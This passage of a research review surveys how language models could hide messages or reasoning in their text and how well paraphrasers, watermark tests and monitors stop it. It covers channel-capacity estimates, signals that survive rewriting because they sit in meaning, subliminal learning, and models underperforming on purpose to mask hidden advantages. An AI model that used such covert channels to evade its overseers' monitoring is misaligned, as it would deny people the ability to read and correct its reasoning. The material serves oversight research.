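Five language models were then asked to refactor 250 marked files, which means restructuring the code without changing its behaviour. The payload did not survive in any of the files that GPT-4.1 rewrote. It survived in one file each for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and in four for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The weakest rewriter, GPT-3.5-turbo, left it readable in 32.8% of files. This model often renamed only some of the variables, or changed the program's structure but kept the old names.

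Choi and colleagues describe the loss as an information-theoretic barrier for any watermark of this kind, because a rewriter that chooses every name and form of expression afresh is a perfect paraphraser. The stronger models seem to have come close to perfect paraphrasing. But a payload in the program's behaviour, such as how it handles an unusual input, would have to survive any rewrite that preserves that behaviour.

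The detector had to recover the entire payload for a file to count as surviving, so some information could remain even when the survival rate was near zero. Without error correction, a receiver who reads each of 24 bits with 80% accuracy gets all of them right in only about one in 200 files, yet each file conveys nearly 7 bits of information on average. Choi and colleagues' error correction would recover the full payload from some of these files, so probably less than 7 bits per file remained, but the test can't rule out a few.

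### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

Paraphrasers change words but are meant to keep the meaning, so some researchers have put the watermark in the meaning instead. They use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as the coordinates of a point in space, a sentence and its paraphrases should lie close together.

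PMark, which Huo, Liu and colleagues introduced in *PMARK* (2025), has the language model draft several candidates for the next sentence. A program measures how far each candidate lies in a secret direction, then picks one at random from the upper or lower half, depending on the key. Both halves are equally likely, so averaged over all keys the sentences follow the model's usual distribution. A paraphrase destroys the evidence in a sentence only if it moves the sentence across the line between the halves. Huo and colleagues proved that the share of natural sentences close to this line limits the risk of such a crossing.

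SemField, the watermark in the title of Gumma and colleagues' paper, adds up the embeddings of all the sentences so far instead of judging each sentence separately. It always picks the candidate sentence that moves the total furthest in the secret direction. The detector computes the same total for the finished text. Rearranging the sentences has no effect, because a sum doesn't depend on order. In a second version, the first sentence determines whether the rest of the text moves in the secret direction or the opposite one.

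Gumma and colleagues compared these watermarks on 500 prompts from news articles. PEGASUS and PARROT paraphrased each sentence separately, while DIPPER and Qwen3.8-27B rewrote the whole document. The table gives the share of watermarked texts from Qwen3-1.7B that the detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. SIR is a token-level watermark that favours similar words after passages with similar meanings.

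| Watermark | Unedited | PEGASUS | PARROT | DIPPER | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 80% | 88% | 45% | 11% |
| SIR | 99% | 86% | 91% | 69% | 27% |
| PMark | 99% | 81% | 88% | 52% | 23% |
| SemField | 97% | 93% | 94% | 88% | 71% |
| SemField, second version | 100% | 95% | 96% | 86% | 76% |

PMark puts its watermark in the meaning, but it did no better than the green list when the paraphraser worked sentence by sentence, and it did worse than SIR against every paraphraser. On texts from another model, OPT-1.3B, PMark beat the green list by 4 and 13 percentage points under the two sentence-level paraphrasers. PMark may have done poorly on rewritten documents because it gives each sentence its own key bits. If a rewrite merges two sentences, the detector may compare all the later ones with the wrong bits, which is the same alignment problem with sentences instead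 of words.

SemField avoids the problem by reducing a whole document to a single number. On texts from OPT-1.3B, paraphrasing by Qwen3.8-27B lowered the average score from 4.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, which is usually still enough for detection. The detector also caught 72% to 81% of marked texts after Gumma and colleagues deleted 80% of the sentences at random. Shortening a trace therefore does not reliably remove a signal that runs through all of its content.

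SemField carries little information for the length of the text, however, because its single number gives only a yes or no for an entire document. Suppose that a sender transmits one bit by either marking a document or leaving it unmarked, with equal probability. At the threshold in the table, about 0.47 bits per document survive the rewrite by Qwen3.8-27B with SemField, and about 0.04 with the green list.

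PMark could convey more, because each sentence can supply a separate piece of evidence. But Huo and colleagues describe the evidence from a single secret direction as extremely sparse compared with that from a token-level watermark, which provides evidence at every token. They therefore use several directions at once, each of which halves the number of remaining candidates. In Gumma and colleagues' tests, the watermarks that choose among candidates had 64 to choose from for each sentence. That choice can convey at most log₂ 64, or 6 bits, before any rewriting, and for each further bit the model would have to write twice as many candidates.

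A sender who picks each sentence from 64 candidates can hide at most 6 bits per sentence, or 48 bits per kilobyte if a kilobyte holds about eight sentences. That is only about 8% of the entropy that Roger and Greenblatt measured in a model's answers, which works out at about 615 bits per kilobyte. The limit comes from drafting and discarding whole sentences, which a sender who can plan its content directly would not have to do.

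### Watermarks compared with hidden reasoning

Watermark tests, like any test with known codes, can show that a paraphraser is inadequate but not that it is safe. Watermarks also work under restrictions that would not apply to a model hiding its reasoning. A provider's watermark has to suit any text a user asks for, including translations and other texts that leave little freedom, and it must not change the answer. PURA and the green list therefore use only the choice of words. A reasoning model can also hide information in its choice of content, such as which example to work through. PMark and SemField use some of this freedom, but their developers tested them on news stories, which can continue in many directions, whereas the next line of a calculation rarely has 64 continuations with different meanings.

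Avoiding false accusations makes watermarks even less efficient. Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed about 800 tokens because their detector was allowed to flag only one unmarked text in 100,000. With the same surplus of green tokens, a detector allowed to flag one in 100 needs only about 240. Multi-bit watermarks have a related problem because their decoders produce a message from any text, including text written by people. Xu and colleagues set a threshold for rejecting unmarked text by running their detector on 4,000 human texts. In the scheme that Kim and colleagues build on, the detector accepts a block of text only if it finds a codeword fixed in advance.

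A model that reads its own trace can benefit from a hint that is only usually right, and it doesn't have to prove anything to a third party. At 60% bit accuracy, the chance of reading a 24-bit user number correctly is about one in 200,000, which makes the number useless. But if all 24 bits repeat the answer to one yes-or-no question, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time.

Other differences favour the overseer. A person who removes a watermark wants to keep a text that reads well, while an overseer can accept clumsy prose and use the strongest paraphraser available. Both usually lack the key, but an overseer who discovered the code a model uses to hide information could train a paraphraser against it, much like Guo and colleagues' attacker with access to the detector's evidence. Watermarks also depend on precise computation outside the model. PURA runs the same keyed program at every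 token when the text is written and again when it is read. A model would have to learn to do something equivalent by itself.

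## Measurements of hidden bits that pass a paraphraser

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama2-7B-Chat to measure directly how many hidden bits pass a paraphraser. The method works with any model, but these three are now old, so the numbers may not hold for newer writers or paraphrasers.

### How the test works

Each trial uses the encoder, paraphraser and decoder described earlier, with a random bit string as the message. A judge scores the answer's quality before and after paraphrasing. Without the judge, an encoder could hide a lot of information in a nonsensical answer, and a paraphraser could remove all hidden information by returning a useless answer.

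Roger and Greenblatt used a random 256 questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions, many of them open-ended, and 254 multiple-choice mathematics problems from AQUA-RAT. GPT-4 compared each answer with a fixed reference answer, and the score was the share of comparisons that the answer won. On the mathematics problems, they had GPT-4 consider only the apparent quality of the reasoning and ignore whether the final choice was correct, because a paraphraser can easily copy a single letter.

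Two of the six encoding schemes were watermarks adapted to carry a message. Two others put the message in one fixed part of the answer, where each permitted text stood for a different message. In the last two, a language model had to work out for itself how to hide a 30-bit message, and another copy of the model had to recover the message.

GPT-4 wrote most of the answers, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did all the paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt deliberately used a weaker model to paraphrase, because one that could read the hidden message might pass it on. Llama2-7B-Chat wrote the watermarked answers, because watermarking requires access to the writing model's word probabilities.

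The plain paraphraser had instructions to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. The context-aware paraphraser had instructions to keep only the information relevant to the question.

### Results

Before paraphrasing, some schemes conveyed several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all conveyed less than 2 bits. Only the two schemes in which the model invented its own hiding method still conveyed more than 1 bit, and they also lowered quality the most.

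Roger and Greenblatt report the result as 3 bits per kilobyte of text, but the conversion from bits per answer depends on how long the answers are. GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematics answers averaged 748 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is about 2.7 bits per kilobyte. GPT-4's averaged 1,120 bytes, so 2 bits per answer would be about 1.8 bits per kilobyte.

For comparison, they estimated the entropy of Llama2-7B-Chat's answers by adding up the entropy of the model's choice at each token. The mathematics answers had 521 bits in 807 bytes, or about 646 bits per kilobyte. The AlpacaEval answers had slightly less, at 615 bits per kilobyte, even though mathematics seems to leave a writer less freedom. These totals include both wording and meaning. Three bits per kilobyte is about half a percent of either figure, so the schemes that survived paraphrasing used very little of the entropy in the text. A model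 that writes more predictably would have less entropy to use.

Paraphrasing lowered the AlpacaEval scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo's and GPT-4's answers by 8%, even when the answers hid nothing. On AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the difference in quality between the two models. To check whether a context-aware paraphraser was just answering the question again, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo write new reasoning for the math problems, both with and without GPT-4's final answer as a hint. GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases of GPT-4's reasoning scored better than both sets of new reasoning and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage.

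A paraphraser can still change the content. In one of their sample answers, about the chance of drawing a king and then a heart, the original multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The context-aware paraphrase corrected the product to 1/208 but still put the chance of drawing a king at 1/52 instead of 4/52. This correction would destroy any message hidden in the multiplication error, but it also changes the reasoning that an overseer wanted to preserve. The scores for the mathematics problems would not show such changes, because they ignore the final answer.

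At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the cost. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

### From recovered messages to bits

To estimate capacity, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. If a message has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a fraction f of trials, their estimate is

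C = n − H(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1).

A random message contains n bits of information, and the other two terms subtract what the receiver still does not know. H(f) is the uncertainty about whether the decoded message is right. If it is wrong, the formula treats each of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages as equally likely to be the correct one.

For a long message, the estimate is close to fn − H(f). A 30-bit message that arrives intact 5% of the time therefore gives 1.5 − 0.29, or about 1.2 bits. An average of 2 bits can mean that about 8% of answers deliver all 30 bits and the others deliver nothing, which is a different risk from a steady leak of 2 bits per answer.

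A receiver can often guess a short message, so if the decoder recovers half of all 4-bit messages, the estimate is 1.05 bits, not 2 (half of 4). A test with 4-bit messages cannot detect more than 4 bits per answer, even if the text could carry more.

The number of trials also matters. If the decoder recovers none of 256 messages, the estimate is practically zero. But a true recovery rate of 1.2% would still produce that result about 5% of the time, and for 30-bit messages that rate corresponds to about 0.26 bits per answer. The difference between zero and 0.26 bits could be important over a long series of answers.

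### Partial recovery

The estimate is a lower bound on the information in the decoded message. It uses Fano's inequality in reverse to show how much information a given success rate requires. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that the true figure is higher if the wrong guesses also contain useful information.

They tried two other estimates on the mathematics problems. One treats each bit position as a separate channel that sometimes flips its bit. The other counts how many bits of each decoded message are wrong. Watermark researchers often use overall bit accuracy instead. The table compares three of these four methods on a 30-bit message, assuming enough trials to remove random error. All figures are in bits per message.

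| What the receiver gets | True information | From whole messages | From each bit position | From overall bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole message in 8% of answers, otherwise random bits | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each bit correctly 75% of the time, independently | 5.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| The first ten bits always, the rest at random | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Half of the positions always right, the other half always inverted | 30.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

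In the last row, the overall accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, yet a receiver who knows which positions the paraphraser inverts can read the entire message. A low result from one method can therefore be misleading, so a test should use more than one method.

Roger and Greenblatt found that the choice of method made little difference to their overall results. Partial recovery was therefore probably rare with their schemes, but it may not be with others. Their decoders also gave only one guess per answer. A receiver that tracked the probability of each possible message could combine weak evidence from several answers.

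Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, report full recovery, bit accuracy and the amount of decoder output separately. They hid messages in answers written by two 7-billion-parameter language models, using several methods, one of which used synonyms. They required every message to decode perfectly before rewriting, so that a faulty encoder would not make rewriting look like an effective defence. Rewriting every answer by a fixed procedure prevented full recovery of 103 of the 104 synonym messages. They caution that useful information may survive even when the complete message cannot be recovered.

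The result also depended on rewriting every answer. When a detector set to limit false alarms decided which answers to rewrite, the defence stopped only one of the 104 messages. A more sensitive setting stopped more messages, but it also altered 35 of the 104 answers that contained no message.

### Why 3 bits per kilobyte is not an upper limit

Roger and Greenblatt measured only six schemes, and another might do better. In the watermark tests, PURA got more than 3 bits per kilobyte past paraphrasers, although these were not the paraphrasers Roger and Greenblatt used.

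Roger and Greenblatt nevertheless consider their method a conservative guide to what models could do by themselves. Their encoders and decoders are programs that can call language models many times, compute hash functions and write long private notes. A model that hides information while it writes has only the limited computation available for each token. Their encoders and decoders also share a scheme and settings fixed in advance, whereas a model would have to coordinate with itself across different situations. And people can spend hundreds of hours improving a scheme, then keep the most useful results out of the training data.

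They concede that this argument would fail if long training led a model to better schemes, such as ones that rely on an understanding of language that people cannot easily draw out of it. This objection is stronger now than in 2023 because models have improved so much. Tests of hand-built schemes cannot measure how well models can learn to hide information.

Roger and Greenblatt's test favours the overseer because they assume that the overseer trains the paraphraser after the reasoning model's weights are fixed. They therefore excluded schemes that exploit a weakness in one particular paraphraser, reasoning that further training would remove it. But they used GPT-3.5-Turbo with a prompt and did not train a paraphraser, so their figure leaves out some leaks that could get past a paraphraser used without that training.

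### A paraphraser that misses some messages

According to Roger and Greenblatt, a paraphraser that is weaker than the writer has two kinds of difficulty. It may understand the text but be unable to write an acceptable substitute. For instance, if a trace uses an unusual example to explain an abstract idea, the paraphraser may recognize that the choice could carry a message but be unable to find another example that works. Or it may not understand the text well enough to identify what it can change. In computer code, telling whether two steps can safely swap places can require a deep understanding of the whole program.

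They suggest making the writer's choices easier to standardise, such as by penalising answers that use an obscure example when a well-known one would do. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo rated how suspicious each answer looked, and high ratings led to a penalty. This ruled out the most blatant schemes. But when the encoder took the check into account, one scheme still conveyed an average of 2 bits through the context-aware paraphraser without a penalty. Its answers scored only slightly worse than answers with no hidden message.

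Roger and Greenblatt explain this with a simple formula. Suppose that a scheme hides n bits per answer, and that the encoding model and the paraphraser can each spot the hidden message in a fraction q of cases. The message gets through if the side that hid it can recognise it and the paraphraser cannot. If the two abilities are independent, this happens with probability q(1 − q), so the capacity is approximately

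nq(1 − q).

For a 30-bit message, this gives 2.7 bits when q is 10% or 90%, and 7.5 bits when q is 50%. Even a paraphraser that detects nine out of ten messages lets through almost as much information as the highest rates in their experiments, and more would get through with a longer message.

The formula assumes that the two models recognise messages independently, which is questionable. If they recognise the same messages, the paraphraser removes everything the receiver could have read, and the capacity is zero. Similar models may well come close to this. The formula also assumes that both models are equally capable, but a trusted paraphraser is supposed to be weaker. If the receiver recognises 90% of messages and the paraphraser only 50%, the same reasoning gives 30 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 13.5 bits. An overseer therefore needs a paraphraser that is too weak to take part in the scheme but strong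 enough to notice everything that does not belong in the text. These two requirements conflict more as the reasoning model improves.

### Measuring a channel that may be closed

When a paraphraser destroys a message completely, random error can make it look as though a little got through. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, explains how this affects the formula 1 − H(a), which converts a receiver's bit accuracy a into capacity. A receiver that is only guessing has a true accuracy of 50%, but a limited number of trials will usually give slightly more or less. The formula counts deviations in either direction as information, so they do not cancel out.

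The average error is easy to work out. Near 50%, the formula is close to (2 / ln 2)(a − ½)², and after N guesses the average of (a − ½)² is 1/(4N). A closed channel therefore appears to convey about

1 / (2N ln 2) ≈ 0.72/N

bits per use. With 256 trials of a 30-bit message and a separate estimate for each position, this adds up to 0.08 bits per message. That is negligible beside a result of 2 bits, but not for an overseer who wants to know whether a channel is fully closed. In the same way, Roger and Greenblatt's estimate based on the number of wrong bits gave 0.1 bits when they applied it to 256 random messages.

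Metere instead estimates the mutual information directly from a table that counts how often each sent bit led to each received bit. This estimate is also too high on average, so Metere subtracts the Miller–Madow correction,

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2),

where r and c are the numbers of rows and columns in the table, and replaces any negative result with zero. For a table with two rows and two columns, the correction equals the average error calculated above. If the decoder always gives the same output, the table has only one column, and both the estimate and the correction are exactly zero. If the decoder guesses at random, replacing negative results with zero brings back about half of the error.

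Metere applied this to a program that replaces synonyms, contractions and passive constructions with one standard form. The receiver's accuracy fell to 51.6%, which the accuracy formula would convert to 0.0007 bits per use. By the corrected estimate, no information survived. Theory predicts this, because the program standardised the same kinds of choice that the encoders used.

The correction does not solve the larger problem of partial recovery. Metere combines all bit positions in one table, so the estimate would miss the full 30 bits in the last row of the earlier comparison. Counting whole messages in such a table would not help either, because in 256 trials each random 30-bit message would almost certainly occur only once. If the decoded messages were also all different, the table would appear to show 8 bits of information, the logarithm of 256, even if the decoder was guessing. The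 Miller–Madow correction would then subtract 183 bits, and the result would be zero whether or not the message had survived. Any practical estimate for long messages has to assume something about how errors occur.

### The steganographic gap

All these measurements need a known message to compare with the decoder's output. With a real reasoning trace, nobody knows whether there is a message or what it might be. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure how much a trace helps two different readers. The receiver is the model suspected of using hidden information. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the trace, and

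gap = (receiver's gain from the trace) − (sentinel's gain from the trace).

If the score is accuracy, the gap is in percentage points. A positive gap means the trace contains something useful that only the receiver can exploit. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the share of the trace's usefulness that the sentinel cannot exploit.

In one test, a model was trained to track a series of coin flips using four private codewords. Its trace improved its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that knew none of the codewords missed 92% of that benefit, while one that knew two of them gained 37 points from the trace and missed 29%.

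The gap measures how much hidden information helps the receiver with a task, rather than capacity. A single hidden bit that settles the answer can produce a large gap, and a long message that is irrelevant to the task produces none. This makes the gap more relevant to whether hidden information affects behaviour, but the auditor has to choose a suitable task. Anwar and colleagues describe other ways to get a wrong result. The receiver could deliberately underperform to hide its advantage, or act on the information only after the test. A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can also create a gap when nothing is hidden.

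The comparison also separates information that survives paraphrasing from information that is hidden. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan from its own summary. Training led it to signal the decision through the summary's tone. The trained model and an untrained sentinel both predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. A paraphraser that preserves tone would preserve this signal, but any capable overseer could read it too.

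### Signals in formatting, wording and meaning

Anwar and colleagues used a similar loan task to compare how paraphrasing affects different kinds of signal. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B to put a one-bit signal into a summary, indicating which of two nationalities the applicant had. The correct decision depended entirely on nationality. A reader who could not recover it and relied on the applicant's finances would be right only about 70% of the time.

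Of the six signals, two were in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning. One of the meaning signals presented the same facts in a good or bad light, and the other raised doubts about matters that the application did not mention. The untrained version of the same model paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each signal. The light prompt was an instruction to keep all details, and the thorough prompt was an instruction to disrupt every possible hiding place while keeping the content.

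The table shows how often the receiver made the correct decision after paraphrasing. Without paraphrasing, it was always right. The last column compares the receiver with a sentinel that had learned the task from ordinary summaries.

| Signal | Light paraphrase | Thorough paraphrase | Gap after thorough paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first signal | 100% | 61% | 13 points |
| Formatting, second signal | 96% | 74% | 8 points |
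| Wording, first signal | 84% | 38% | −32 points |
| Wording, second signal | 50% | 52% | −21 points |
| Meaning, invented doubts | 100% | 95% | 42 points |
| Meaning, good or bad light | 100% | 100% | 30 points |

With the thorough prompt, 68% to 83% of the pairs of neighbouring words were new in the summaries whose signal lay in the meaning. Yet the receiver read one signal perfectly and the other correctly 95% of the time. If the two nationalities are equally common, 95% accuracy means that at least 0.71 of the original 1 bit survived.

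The results for wording are less clear. The 38% in the third row is well below the 50% that guessing would give. Some information probably survived, since a receiver that reversed its decisions would have been right 62% of the time. The thorough paraphrase may have swapped the signal's meaning in many summaries. Anwar and colleagues instead interpret the negative gap as a sign that paraphrasing disrupted the signal.

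Accuracy above 50% does not prove that the signal survived either, because the finances also help to predict the decision. The 74% accuracy for the second formatting signal is only 8 points higher than that of the sentinel, which did not know the code. Comparing against the sentinel can also overstate the hidden information. On the original summaries with the first formatting signal, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time, because their style was unlike that of the summaries it had learned from. When it rewrote the summaries in its own style before predicting, its accuracy rose to 65%, so about a third of the measured 52-point gap was due to unfamiliar style.

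The thorough paraphrase also damaged ordinary content. A language model compared 100 pairs of originals and paraphrases for each signal, and judged that the content was preserved in 94% to 100% of pairs with the light paraphrase but only 76% to 88% with the thorough one. One paraphrase turned annual expenses into monthly ones without changing the figure, overstating them twelvefold. Another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". On summaries with no hidden signal, the sentinel's accuracy on loans it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59% after thorough paraphrasing, apparently because vague wording replaced unfavourable figures.

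Each summary carried only one bit, so the experiment does not measure how much information the meaning of a text can carry. Anwar and colleagues created the signals through direct training, and they expect signals that arise on their own in reinforcement learning to be noisier and easier to disrupt. A writer can present the same facts in many ways in a loan summary, but may have fewer options, though still some, in mathematical reasoning.

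## Tests on the reasoning of real models

An ordinary reasoning model has no known hidden message to check for, so a test can measure the model's accuracy instead. If the model gets part of its answer from information hidden in the wording of its trace, paraphrasing the trace should lower its accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the wording probably contributed little.

Like Anwar and colleagues' gap between receiver and sentinel, this paraphrase test detects only hidden information that helps with the task. The test is also less sensitive when the trace does less to improve accuracy. If writing a trace raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, losing all the information in its wording can't lower accuracy by much more than 15 points, and it shouldn't lower accuracy at all on questions the model would have answered correctly without a trace.

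### The first test, in 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the test on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They suspected that training on human ratings might lead a model to encode information in its phrasing. Raters could favour answers that were both correct and short, or they could penalise certain reasoning, which would teach the model to disguise it.

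The traces averaged four sentences. A language model reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the original model continued from the reworded opening and gave its answer. Lanham and colleagues did not rely on rewording whole traces, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and a paraphrase would repeat it. They also hid the question from the paraphraser, which might otherwise have added its own reasoning.

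Accuracy with reworded openings closely matched accuracy with the originals on almost all tasks. However, nearly all the evidence comes from AQuA, the algebra problems that Roger and Greenblatt also used, because it was the only task where writing a trace changed accuracy much. A trace raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, while its effect on the other seven tasks ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 4. On the easier school science questions, the model scored 96% with or without a trace, so a paraphraser could have destroyed all the hidden information in the trace without affecting the score.

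The model also wrote the rest of the trace itself after each rewording. If a rewording removed a hidden step that the model could work out again, the model could have hidden it again in the text it wrote next. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged the more basic problem that they had no independent way to find out how the model really reasoned.

### Training on paraphrased traces

Today's reasoning models have had far more opportunity to develop a code than that model did. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many traces and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If a quirk of wording helps, training can strengthen it too, even if a human reader wouldn't understand why it helps.

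In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for such a code in an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model. In exploratory runs, they paraphrased each paragraph as the model wrote it and had the model continue from the paraphrase, but this seemed to distract the model. Even without paraphrasing, asking the model to put its thoughts in marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by 7%, so a drop under live paraphrasing would have been hard to interpret.

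The researchers used the paraphraser to prepare training data instead:

1. They collected 10,000 traces in which the checkpoint had solved a mathematics problem correctly.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, rewrote the traces. It had instructions to standardise certain features and use common formatting, and it chose its words with some randomness.
3. The researchers trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had learned only to predict text, to imitate the original traces. They trained another copy to imitate the paraphrases.
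4. Both copies then solved MATH problems, writing their own traces from beginning to end with no paraphraser involved.

If the original traces had worked partly through a code in their wording, the second copy would have learned from traces with a damaged code and should have done worse. Its score was only about 1.4 percentage points lower, whereas having a trace at all raised the score by more than 50 points.

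How much encoded reasoning is compatible with a gap of 1.4 points depends on how thoroughly the paraphraser broke the link between wording and reasoning. After reading the paraphrases, the researchers judged that it must have broken at least a fifth of that link. If so, breaking the whole link would have lowered the score by at most about five times as much, or 7 points, which is no more than a seventh of what the trace added to the score.

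This bound is looser than it looks. Each score came from 1,500 attempts and has a standard error of about 1 point. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gap could easily be 4 points, and five times that is 20. The error in the gap is probably smaller because both copies answered the same questions. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much reasoning is hidden, because a small part of the visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit. In that case, more reasoning could be hidden than the scores suggest.

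However, the paraphrases changed more than the wording. In one trace, the checkpoint had correctly worked out that an expression equals −2 and then decided to double-check. The paraphrase replaced its hesitation with "This is wrong." A rewrite like that loses the model's degree of confidence, which a paraphrase that strictly preserved meaning would have kept. The second copy's accuracy held up despite both this damage and the loss of the original wording.

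### Chunks, missing words and smaller models

In one variant, the paraphraser used a slightly different prompt and rewrote each trace in separate chunks. This made the style less consistent within a trace, which should disrupt a code more. The copy trained on these paraphrases did slightly worse than the one trained on whole-trace paraphrases. The comparison isn't exact, because for the main experiment the researchers dropped the roughly 10% of traces whose length changed by more than a quarter in paraphrasing, but they didn't do this for the chunked version.

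They also tried deleting words at random, a cruder way to damage a code, using a weaker base model. Deleting 5% of the words before training lowered the model's accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. Accuracy did not differ significantly between original and paraphrased traces. The researchers called the result ambiguous, since a base model has trouble learning from badly damaged text even if it never contained a code. Four weaker base models all did much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, but original and paraphrased traces again gave similar results.

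A trace might also help because its length gives a model more room to compute, whatever the words are. To check this, the researchers trained a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It did poorly, as did a model trained to answer with an empty trace. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had likewise found no gain in accuracy when they put rows of dots in place of the reasoning.

### Objections to the result

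The copy trained on original traces scored only slightly below the model that wrote them, so it had learned most of what made the traces effective. A base model might need more than 10,000 examples to learn a subtle code, in which case the two copies' scores would match because neither had learned it, even if the original model depended on it. But then the copy trained on original traces should have scored well below the original model.

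The choice of paraphraser also matters, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from the same developer as the model under test and might have recognised a shared code and passed it on. The researchers would have been very surprised by this, since the older model would have had to know a code that the newer one developed in its own training, but they agreed that other paraphrasers were worth trying. They chose Sonnet partly because it was hard to get the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to rewrite long texts.

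A paraphraser can also preserve a code without detecting it. If it always swaps two formats for each other, it acts like the channel that flips every bit, and a model trained on the paraphrases could learn the translated code. Standardising the format and choosing words at random both make this less likely, and the paraphrases showed signs of both. The estimate that at least a fifth of the link was broken allows for many such failures, but the researchers based it on reading the paraphrases, not on a measurement.

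Mathematics is a reasonable place to look for hidden information, even though nobody penalises a model for showing its working. A model could develop a code simply because it is more efficient than English, which takes many words to express a calculation. Companies do a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, so such a code had ample opportunity to appear. Mathematics is also one of the few subjects in which a trace helps enough for the test to detect a loss. However, the experiment allowed fairly long traces, which reduces the pressure to compress. The test also provides little evidence about models that developers have penalised for visible plans to cheat, because those penalties create an incentive to hide reasoning and not just shorten it.

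The most serious objection is that information carried by the meaning survives paraphrasing, so the test misses it. A model biased towards a certain answer could omit its real reason and write a plausible argument for the same answer. A paraphraser would preserve that argument, and the trace would mislead its reader without any secret code. The researchers guessed that models did this as little as they encoded information in the wording, but the experiment provides no evidence for that guess. This gap matters because Anwar and colleagues' signals in the meaning largely survived even a thorough rewrite.

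### Signals that nobody designed

A text can also carry information that its writer never meant to hide. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained more than plain numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model on about 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

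The same thing happened with reasoning traces. Students trained only on correct solutions to mathematics problems gave some malicious answers when the solutions came from a teacher that earlier training had made malicious. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

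A model picked up the preference when it was trained on the number sequences, but not when it only read them in its prompt. The signal in each sequence can be extremely faint, because training adds it up over thousands of them. Identifying one of 16 animals takes 4 bits, so each of 10,000 sequences would need to supply only 0.0004 bits. A test that counts hidden bits in single answers, as Roger and Greenblatt's did, could not detect so little.

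Paraphrasing nevertheless appears to be effective against subliminal learning. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that small changes to the training data, such as paraphrased prompts, were usually enough to suppress it. That is encouraging for developers who want to train one model on another's traces. But the paraphraser is also a model with its own traits, and if it shares a base model with the student, its rewriting could replace the teacher's signal with its own. Using an unrelated paraphraser avoids this problem and also addresses the objection about shared codes in the Claude experiment.

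### How well models control their own reasoning text

To hide information on purpose, a model needs some control over how it writes its trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this control in 13 models. It used more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. They often noted in the trace that they were failing to comply, but still didn't correct it.

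*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper on the same tests, gives the example of instructing a model to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in its reasoning 5% of the time. Models followed them more often in their answers than in their reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, as did models told that they were being monitored, but control declined as the reasoning got longer.

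OpenAI concluded that the models' control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but described its tasks as proxies for the real concern. A model that can't follow an instruction about its wording might still learn a code in training, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did when Roger and Greenblatt rewarded it for doing so. *NEST* tested 34 models, up to the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that even the best could not sustain hidden reasoning inside innocuous text.

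Later models have more control over what appears in their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to Taylor and colleagues, some are doing so faster than the institute expected. A Chinese press account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which models had to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly instructed to leave the content out, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

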